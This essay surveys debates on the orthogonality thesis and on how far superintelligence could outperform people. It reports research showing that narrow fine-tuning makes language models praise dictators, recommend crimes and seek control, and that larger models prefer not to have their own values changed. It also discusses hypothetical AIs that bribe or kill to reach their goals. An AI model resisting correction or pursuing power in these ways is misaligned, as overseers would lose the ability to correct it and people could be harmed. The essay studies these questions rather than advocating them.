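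This establishes that each goal has a best possible machine, but that machine might still be mediocre. Armstrong argues more persuasively that anyone who denies the thesis must claim there is some goal that even a rich, highly motivated human society could not pursue effectively. That is hard to believe, since people work competently toward almost any goal, including the logistics of genocide, for a salary or under threat.

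To move from possible machines to ones that people could build, Armstrong starts with the goals that humans already have. Saints, serial killers and conceptual artists have all existed, so if human-level AI is possible, an AI with goals like theirs should be too, at least as a digital copy of such a person's brain. He then extends the argument to other goals with a thought experiment. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, without becoming any less intelligent. A programmer could put both roles into one system. A simple monitor would, for example, count paperclips and erase the planner if the count fell short. The planner would need only to value its own survival for the system as a whole to make paperclips.

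Armstrong's best argument about superhuman machines involves an *oracle*, a superintelligence that does nothing but answer questions accurately. If a human-level AI with an arbitrary goal could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, the pair would act like a superintelligence with that goal. Every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions, so anyone who denies that the pair could exist must explain why only machines with certain goals could have this skill. However, the pair works only if the AI asks good questions and the oracle answers them whatever their purpose.

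Armstrong thinks he has made the construction claim more likely but has not proved it. *A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues mainly against the extreme view that *every* superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals. Even if that view is wrong, superintelligences could still tend strongly toward certain goals. For example, nearly all developers want machines that are safe for people, and a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility.

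### One kind of intelligence or two?

The usual case for extinction risk from AI rests on two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that these premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They argue that a machine needs human-like *general intelligence* to escape human control, which includes thinking about its own goals and sometimes changing them. The orthogonality thesis holds for *instrumental intelligence*, which finds ways to reach a given goal without ever questioning it. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

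Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the standard story, this machine works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it never works out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why its reasoning would stop short of that. They argue that a program that considers only the board is harmless, but one that can reason about power supplies and bribes should also be able to question the goal of winning at Go.

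Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it can judge whether another goal would be better only by the standard of its present one. A machine whose goal is to produce paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it would usually keep its goal. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its goal, and offers a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

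He gives a similar answer about the Go player. It can consider the idea that killing everyone would be bad, just as a person can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the idea is false, and a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe falsehoods.

This defence of the possibility claim works, but it assumes that the machine has a definite final goal from the start. Häggström doubts that humans do. He suggests that people try out different aims in life because they cannot see clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. The same might be true of a trained AI system. If so, reflection could change its goals, as Müller and Cannon expect, but not necessarily for the better.

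Müller and Cannon also suspect that superhuman planning would require understanding people, including how they reason about ethics. That seems right for any machine that has to persuade or negotiate. But a machine could understand ethics without acting ethically, just as a successful swindler understands honesty well and uses that understanding to cheat honest people.

### If there are moral truths

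*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or believes. Some moral realists expect a sufficiently rational mind to see these truths and follow them. Armstrong mentions one argument for this, based on the work of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents.

Häggström accepts that a view of this kind could defeat his reply, and he admits that his defence of stable goals is slightly circular, because it presupposes that such goals are possible. But he points out that moral realism alone would not defeat the reply. It must also be true that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral truth, and that any such agent who knows it is compelled to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each an even chance and treated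 them as independent would put the chance that all three are true at one in eight.

The last is the hardest to accept, because people often seem to know what is right and do something else. A defender can reply that these people don't fully understand what they claim to know, but then the defender needs a test for full understanding other than good behaviour.

Even a machine that followed the moral truth might not be good for humans. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in his 2014 book, considered what would follow if the true morality were to maximize pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace them with something better at it. Bostrom suggested setting the Milky Way aside for people and giving up the other galaxies.

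### Intelligence that comes with values

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because the two evolved together in living things. An animal that tastes a bitter berry predicts harm and judges the berry bad in one step, and spits it out before the poison can kill it. Vision similarly picks out dangers and opportunities and largely filters out the rest.

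Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs such filters because of the *frame problem*, the impossibility of checking everything that might be relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face some 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Large language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they absorb human values along with the facts. Heylighen argues that a model asked for a plan to maximize paperclip production would never propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that step plausible. He also thinks that forcing a machine to pursue one goal above all else would make it less creative and less intelligent, an objection that, unlike the others, concerns how capable a machine could be.

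Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, however, because programs beat every human champion without examining all the sequences of moves. They filter moves by estimating who is winning, and that estimate serves only the goal of winning. He is right that a machine acting in the open world needs a much richer sense of what matters, and that today's models get theirs largely from human writing. But someone can know what is relevant to a goal without approving of it, as a detective does when working out what a murderer would find relevant.

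### Narrow training, broad effects

Experiments show that a small amount of further training can change the values a language model has absorbed. Betley and colleagues (2025) took a model with ordinary safety training and *fine-tuned* it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, according to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

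According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Betley and colleagues' comparison models did not change in this way, whether they were trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The change therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the flawed code, not on the flaws alone.

Other researchers have found the effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, with different training data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists bad medical advice and examples of cheating to get a high score among the data that can cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control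 and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations.

Nadaf looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay largely along the same few directions. Blocking those directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding activity along those directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers.

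These results suggest that narrow training can activate a character that the model could already portray. But they come from one model, and blocking the directions also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tune was teaching, so it may just have prevented the model from learning from the training. Nadaf's own fine-tunes on code also didn't reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

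The results are evidence both for and against the orthogonality thesis. Training on a few thousand examples was enough to turn a model against its earlier values, and it could still give coherent answers (the scoring counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also reasonably coherent). So a model can be fluent without having good values. But the values changed together, which would be unexpected if training could set each goal separately.

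### Values in more capable models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether models' values become more orderly as the models improve. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they occurred in less than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The researchers also fitted a *utility function* to each model's choices. This function gives each outcome a number and predicts that the model will choose the outcome with the higher number. It fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

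Larger models also made choices more similar to one another's. They were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their own values changed. Mazeika and colleagues found some values that no developer would have wanted. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

If more capable models have more similar values, ability and values are correlated in practice, but intelligence itself may not lead to those values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from much the same text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train equally capable models on very different text.

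In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the values are as coherent as they look. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that chooses an outcome over some alternative should choose an improved version at least as often. They had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, and counted the cases in which a model never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved.

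| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size did better when they could reason before answering, and the middle-sized model did better than the largest. The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven results counts as a failure. If the results came in random order with no ties, only one set in 5,040 would pass, so even the lowest score in the table is higher than random ordering would produce. But a model that always rejected the outcome would also pass, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

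Models' choices between descriptions may also have little to do with their behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman found that utility functions predicted an average of 94.4 percent of seven models' remaining choices. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, reports that Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use these preferences to get better work out of the models.

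Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models start on the tasks they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Some weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for work tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. So there is some support for a link between capability and coherence, but the strength of the link depends on the test.

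Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Developers train models to be helpful and to do tedious work, so Wang and colleagues conclude that training objectives do not explain these preferences. The researchers could not examine the models before fine-tuning, so the origin of the preferences remains unknown.

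### Why training ties goals to ability

In some programs the goal is a separate part. If a programmer reversed the sign of a chess program's score, the program would play just as skilfully to lose. A language model has no such part to edit. It learns to predict text by many kinds of authors, and each author's knowledge, style and motives appear together in that text. The model stores what it learns about all three in the same set of numbers, and further training adjusts those numbers in whatever way most easily reduces the model's errors.

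A network trained to imitate 6,000 pieces of insecure code could learn a habit confined to code, or it could shift toward writing as a careless or malicious person would. *Follow the Gradient* cites research finding that the general shift is more stable than the narrow habit and fits the training examples better. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* describes a rival explanation, in which the network stores many features in overlapping form, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, nobody has yet tested the competing accounts against one another on the same models and data.

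On either account, the connection comes from the training text and method, and developers add to it by choosing which models to release. A superintelligence produced by a similar process might well have recognizably human values, including bad ones. One that learned mainly by trial and error in simulated worlds would have had much less human writing to learn them from.

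## Limits on what more intelligence can achieve

A superintelligence could outdo people only at tasks with *headroom*, a gap between the best human performance and the best possible. Tic-tac-toe has none. Two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful person.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sorts tasks by how much room for improvement they seem to have. People already do some tasks almost perfectly, such as solving a Rubik's cube. In others, they already get most of the possible value. Grace supposes that forks are about 95 percent as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer working very fast could hardly improve them. Other tasks, such as forecasting the weather far ahead, quickly become *intractable*, meaning that the effort they need grows so fast that extra ability achieves very little.

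Grace expects plenty of headroom where human methods are clearly inefficient. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone might have predicted before calculators existed that machines would be far better at arithmetic. She notices that she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, and a mind with better tools for the subject might far outperform her. She also expects headroom where thinking time limits the speed of progress, and in contests, where a stronger player can always gain at a weaker one's expense. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but calls it an open question.

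A task can have room for improvement in one respect but not in another. Nobody can make a correct proof more correct, but a machine might find it in an hour instead of a decade.

### How close are experts to the limit?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks how far a machine could exceed human experts and how easily it could get there. He starts from research showing that experts mostly recognize situations instead of reasoning them through. In one case he retells, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was also too hot for a small fire, and too quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, which he hadn't known existed.

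People build up this kind of recognition through practice with prompt feedback, so how expert they can become depends on the field. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become very good, but stock brokers, court judges and intelligence analysts don't, according to a 1992 review that Sotala cites. An intelligence analyst, for example, may never find out whether a judgement was right.

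Some fields may be unpredictable for any mind, but predictability also depends partly on who is predicting, as Sotala points out. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory of the atmosphere. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best amateurs were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away, and some of them spent only a few hours a day on it. The other participants must have been well short of the limit of what can be predicted, but we can't tell from the tournament how far the best amateurs were from it.

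Sotala mainly argues that it would be a coincidence if human ability were near the limit. The width of the birth canal restricts brain size, the body can supply the brain with only so much energy, and neurons are slow. These constraints are unrelated to the point at which extra intelligence stops being useful. People also seem to handle only about three causes and six steps when they simulate events in their heads, while computer models can have tens of thousands of variables.

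He thinks a machine could learn mathematics and software security largely from recorded material, but would probably need new experiments in physics. How quickly it got ahead would depend on progress in hardware and algorithms, and he concludes only that a rapid rise can't be ruled out. He expects the machine to revise its plans faster and better than its opponents do, as a strong chess player does without knowing from the first move how the game will end. He rules out the fictional mastermind whose single plan covers every contingency.

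The argument from coincidence is a good reason to expect some headroom, but estimating how much there is in any given field requires looking at the details of that field.

### Chaos

In a *chaotic* system, small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the temperature to within a thousandth of a degree, and the error doubles every day. After ten days, the forecast is wrong by about one degree. If a superintelligence built instruments a thousand times better, its error would start at a millionth of a degree and reach one degree after about twenty days. Each additional ten days of forecasting would require another thousandfold improvement.

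Cutting the initial error by a factor of F extends the forecast by log₂ F doubling times. A thousandfold cut therefore adds 9.97 doubling times, which would be about 50 days if errors took five days to double.

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than this, because it is chaotic on many scales at once. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that in such systems smaller errors grow faster. Tiny disturbances spread upward from small eddies to large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. To use invented numbers, if the first thousandfold improvement added ten days, the second five, and each later one half as much as the last, the total would never reach twenty. This is the strict meaning of the *butterfly effect*, and it would set a limit on forecasting that no mind could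 pass by measuring more precisely.

### Is two weeks the limit for weather?

Meteorologists commonly put the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast at about two weeks. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), that figure is traditionally based on forecasts of one quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level.

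*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the number to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates are a little longer. In one, starting with a tenth of today's error would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others, which compared nearly identical simulations, errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

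Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that learned from past records instead of following equations of physics. They ran it from 732 starting points, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, worked backward through the network to find changes to the starting conditions that would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. After many rounds, the error at ten days had fallen by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. In 61 cases they tuned the starting conditions against 32 days of later weather, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard.

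Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being predicted. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting points to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21 percent at best, and the benefit peaked at four days. Much of the tuning had evidently made up for GraphCast's own flaws. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting points exist and leave open whether anyone can find them in real time.

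Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect altogether, which is a further reason for caution. When a physics-based simulation is run from two almost identical states, the difference between the runs grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the AI models it grows slowly. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast movements of the air. They tested this explanation in a toy system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Models trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast well but had no butterfly effect. Models trained on the full data showed something very like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

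An AI model may be a poor tool for finding the true limit on forecasting, because it may lack the process that sets that limit. The two-week limit looks less firm than it once did, but forecasters who don't know the future have not yet matched the gains made with that knowledge.

The AI weather models do show that forecasts can still improve before reaching the limit of predictability. They beat the best physics-based models on many measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that they learn how small-scale movements affect large-scale ones without inheriting the rapid growth of small errors. The models were trained on about 40 years of data, although scientists had long doubted that anyone could forecast well from past records, and one estimate put the data required at about 10³⁰ years.

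Chaos also matters less for plans that don't depend on distant predictions. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly hoped to predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. Simpler approaches include building a roof, which keeps out rain whenever it comes, and checking the forecast again the next day.

### Problems that are hard to compute

Even with perfect information, working out the best answer can take too long. *Computational complexity theory* studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In a well-known example, a travelling salesman has to visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible round trips, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. A classic method finds the shortest trip without checking them all, but it takes roughly twice as long for each extra city.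 A computer that is a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more cities, because ten doublings multiply the work by about a thousand.

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that problems like this box in any mind, however clever. He complains that people who write about superintelligence grant it godlike powers of calculation and go straight to asking whether it could seize the power grid. His case relies on the belief that no efficient general method exists for these problems, which nearly all experts hold and nobody has proved. (In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, but that did not settle the matter.)

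*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, accepts the mathematics but argues that little follows from it. The usual results show that, in the worst case, any method will be slow on some lists of cities, but these may look nothing like the lists delivery firms have. As the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* also notes, the results mainly concern deterministic methods that must solve every possible instance. Methods that drop one of these requirements can often do very well. Researchers have found the exact shortest route for real lists of up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had found a route for 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. On a delivery round of 1,000 kilometres, an error of that size would add less than 500 metres.

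If people with computers can already get within one part in 2,000 of the best route, the difficulty of finding the best one is no longer a barrier, but a superintelligence can improve on their routes by at most one part in 2,000. It might still find a route sooner, or notice that a firm should move its warehouse.

The limits also apply to people. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots trying to defeat humanity wouldn't need to solve these problems in general, but would need only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us. In Go, for example, working out who is winning on boards of arbitrary size may be even harder than the travelling salesman's problem, but programs beat every human champion without playing perfectly.

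Hardness matters most when someone has deliberately chosen a hard problem, as cryptographers do. A superintelligence might be no better than we are at breaking a good cipher by calculation. But Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency has often read encrypted messages by other means, including stolen keys, bugs planted in computers, and flaws in the software around the cipher.

The essay also answers an argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Under that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no work. Naam's reasoning may still mean that each further improvement takes more work than the last, which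 would slow progress without reversing it.

### Steps that thinking cannot speed up

A *bottleneck* is the step in a process that limits its speed however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for an experiment. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster does the nine months of thinking in under seven hours. The experiment still takes a month, so the whole project runs about ten times faster. If thinking had taken only half the time, the project would run about twice as fast.

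When thinking makes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For the first project it gives 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | If 1,000 times faster | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
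| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If a machine speeds up 90 percent of the work, going from 10 times faster to 1,000 times faster at that part less than doubles the overall speed. Once the machine is fast, the share of the work it can speed up matters more than how fast it is. For a machine that is 1,000 times faster, raising that share from 90 to 99 percent makes the overall work about nine times as fast.

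In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests using an economic concept, the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays fixed. By analogy, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He names five things that could limit a very intelligent machine: the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells take time to grow, for example, and particle physicists can't make up for a missing accelerator by being cleverer.

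Even so, he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speed-up is about what the formula gives when thinking is 90 percent of the work. However, he based his estimate on his judgement about biology and did not measure how biologists spend their time.

François Chollet made a more radical objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that what a person can do depends on their body, tools and society as well as their brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive more than a few days on the sea floor. In his view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, machines and institutions. If only the brain improved, the body, tools or society would soon become the bottleneck.

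Grace makes a similar point with the Manhattan Project, which took something like a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. She concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to match what a whole society can do. But she also thinks that AI systems would probably be better than people at learning from what humanity has written and at coordinating with one another. If so, Chollet's argument applies much more to a single brilliant AI working in isolation than to thousands of copies with access to the internet, laboratories and money. Those copies would still lack know-how that nobody has written down, and people could refuse them that access.

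### Small edges and ways round

A small edge can matter a lot when it applies many times. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the plan about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Gwern gives the example of an investor who beats the market by one percentage point a year, which can amount to a fortune over a long enough period. But the edge has to last. An investor known to beat the market attracts imitators, and large sums are harder to invest well.

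The outcome of a contest depends on the difference between the competitors, so a task with almost no room for improvement can still have a clear winner. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the whole prize. Grace adds that such a victory need not create anything. If superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers, the verdicts may come out much as before. A machine could therefore surpass people at litigation or advertising without making the courts fairer or the products better. This is less reassuring in war, because an army could still lose to the machine.

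An intelligent agent can also look for ways around a bottleneck. Warehouse robots are worse than people at navigating, so engineers put barcodes on the floor to guide them. Amodei expects machines to find such workarounds more and more, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace slow animal trials. Amdahl's law assumes that the steps other than thinking stay the same. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and six one-month experiments, all done in sequence. Faster thinking alone cuts the project from twelve months to about six. If better thinking also shows that two experiments are enough, the project takes about two months, which makes it six times faster instead of twice as fast.

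Whether two experiments would have been enough depends on the experiments. Most of these arguments likewise have the right form but depend on numbers they don't supply. For the travelling salesman problem, mathematicians can prove a minimum length for the route without finding the shortest one, so they know at most how much a given route could be improved. Nobody has a comparable figure for designing a vaccine or negotiating a treaty. The share of a project that is thinking is easier to measure, but it can change once thinking becomes cheap. Because scientists' time costs money, a laboratory has them think for a week to save a day of machine time only if the machine is very expensive. If thinking cost almost nothing, a week of thought would be worthwhile even to save a minute.

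## What differences among people, groups and species show

Records of people's lives show how much small differences in ability have mattered in practice. The best records come from Sweden, Finland and Norway, where for decades the armed forces gave most young men an intelligence test as they reached adulthood. Researchers can link the scores to tax, company and patent records from twenty years later. Since the tests came first, later success can't have caused the scores, although something else, such as a good home, may have caused both.

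### Do the highest earners have the highest scores?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores and wages of about 59,000 Swedish men. Average scores rose with pay over most of the range, but levelled off above roughly €60,000 a year. The plateau was about one standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) above average, which is higher than about 84 percent of people score. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

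Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this, because they thought family advantages and lucky breaks mattered most at the top. They built on a model by Denrell and Liu, which is explained in Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. In the model, each success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled people succeed nearly every time anyway, so early luck adds little for them. Moderately skilled people gain much more from it, and there are far more of them.

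The average ability of successful people is a poor guide to how much ability helps. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 are exceptionally able, and 20 of them reach the top. Of the other 9,900, 198 do, or 2 percent. The exceptionally able people are ten times as likely to reach the top, but they make up only about one in eleven of those who do.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö reported a very different curve in 2024, using records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1 percent of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, and average ability rose fastest near the top. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

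A steep curve at the top doesn't necessarily mean that brilliance counts for more there, because earnings percentiles are bunched together in the middle and spread out at the ends. On a bell curve, the nine percentiles from the 90th to the 99th cover 1.05 SD, while the forty from the 50th to the 90th cover 1.28. Even if expected ability rose in a straight line with earnings, both measured in SDs, a graph of ability against earnings percentiles would bend upward. The figures in an earlier analysis of the Finnish records, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), fit such a straight line well if the correlation is 0.45.

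| Men's earnings percentile | Average test percentile in Finland | Straight-line model |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 60 | 61 |
| 90th | 68 | 66 |
| Top | 80 | 81 |

The model contains no special reward for brilliance. The flat Swedish curve is therefore the one that needs explaining.

### Why the Nordic results differ

persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, a blog post, suggests that the Swedish study caught men earlier in their careers. In the Swedish data, the link between ability and pay grows stronger with years of work, and twenty years in, the curve seems to keep rising near the top. But age can't be the whole answer, because both studies look at men of about the same age. The Swedish earnings cover eleven years centred on age 40, and Terviö used the ages 35 to 45 to match.

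Men of the same age can still be at different career stages, and the two studies chose their samples differently. According to a passage from the Swedish study reproduced in a 2023 post on the blog Wash Park Prophet, the study started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, at ages from 18 to 60. It kept the 59,387 (about 9%) who had a usable test score and a full eleven years of data. Terviö started with all native-born men from certain birth years. If the Swedish rules favoured men who started late, they might have excluded some able men who had been advancing since their early twenties.

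Terviö calls the difference a mystery and offers other possible explanations. The Swedish army tested men before service began, while the Finnish army tested only those who served, about 80 percent. If many future top earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test, their scores would be too low. The two countries may also distinguish wages from investment income differently. Terviö found that leaving out income from men's own businesses made little difference in Finland. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the top 1 percent in Sweden includes about 590 men, enough to estimate their average to within about 0.04 SD, and the flat stretch covers the whole top tenth.

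Studies of wages alone miss investment income, which could matter because ability predicts it much better than it predicts pay. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that among Swedish men, one extra standard deviation of ability went with about 22 percent more labour income and about 80 percent more capital income, such as interest and dividends. The capital income figure excludes men who had none. The gap shrank when they compared brothers, but the effect on capital income was still more than twice the effect on labour income.

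The Nordic studies differ less on how able top earners are. In all three countries, top earners average about one standard deviation above the middle. In Finland, 29 percent of the best-paid 1 percent had the highest score on the army's nine-point scale. At least 4 percent of all men get that score, so at most about 7 percent of the highest scorers can be among the best-paid 1 percent.

High pay is also an imperfect sign of achievement. Böhm found in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* that pay in finance rose steeply even though the people working there became no more talented. A machine much better than humans at investing might earn a great deal, but bankers' salaries are weak evidence of how much better it could be.

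### Executives, politicians and inventors

Chief executives need strategy and social skill, so their test scores are relevant to two of the four areas. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses the conscription test results of nearly all the men who ran Swedish companies. The records cover 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. A psychologist also interviewed each conscript and gave him a *noncognitive* score for qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

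The noncognitive score was the best predictor of becoming a chief executive, followed by intelligence and then height. The median head of a large company, with assets of at least about $1.3 billion, was in the top 17 percent for intelligence and the top 5 percent for the three traits combined. But for every head of a large company, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination of traits than that median and did not run a large company in those seven years. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

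Intelligence scores explained even less of the differences in how executives ran their companies. This may be only weak evidence that intelligence isn't the main factor in business strategy. Boards had already screened out most low scorers, which makes any effect harder to detect, and the best executives may also have taken on the most difficult companies.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same kind of data for Swedish municipal and national politicians. According to a 2016 draft by Dal Bó and colleagues, politicians were on average cleverer and better leaders than the population as a whole. The difference remained after accounting for family background, so well-connected homes don't fully explain it. Politicians' parents were spread remarkably evenly across incomes and social classes. Grace is less impressed, and describes elected representatives'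 scores as the population's curve shifted slightly.

Intelligence seems to matter more for invention. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) combined Finnish records of incomes, patents and test scores, and found that IQ had a larger effect on becoming an inventor than on becoming a doctor or lawyer. IQ accounted for 66 percent of the variation that its model of inventors explained, and parents' education for 16 percent. Parents' education was the largest factor for the other two professions, at 40 percent for doctors and 53 percent for lawyers (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The social origins of inventors*, 2017). According to Terviö, about 7 percent of men with the highest score on the spatial part of the test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median.

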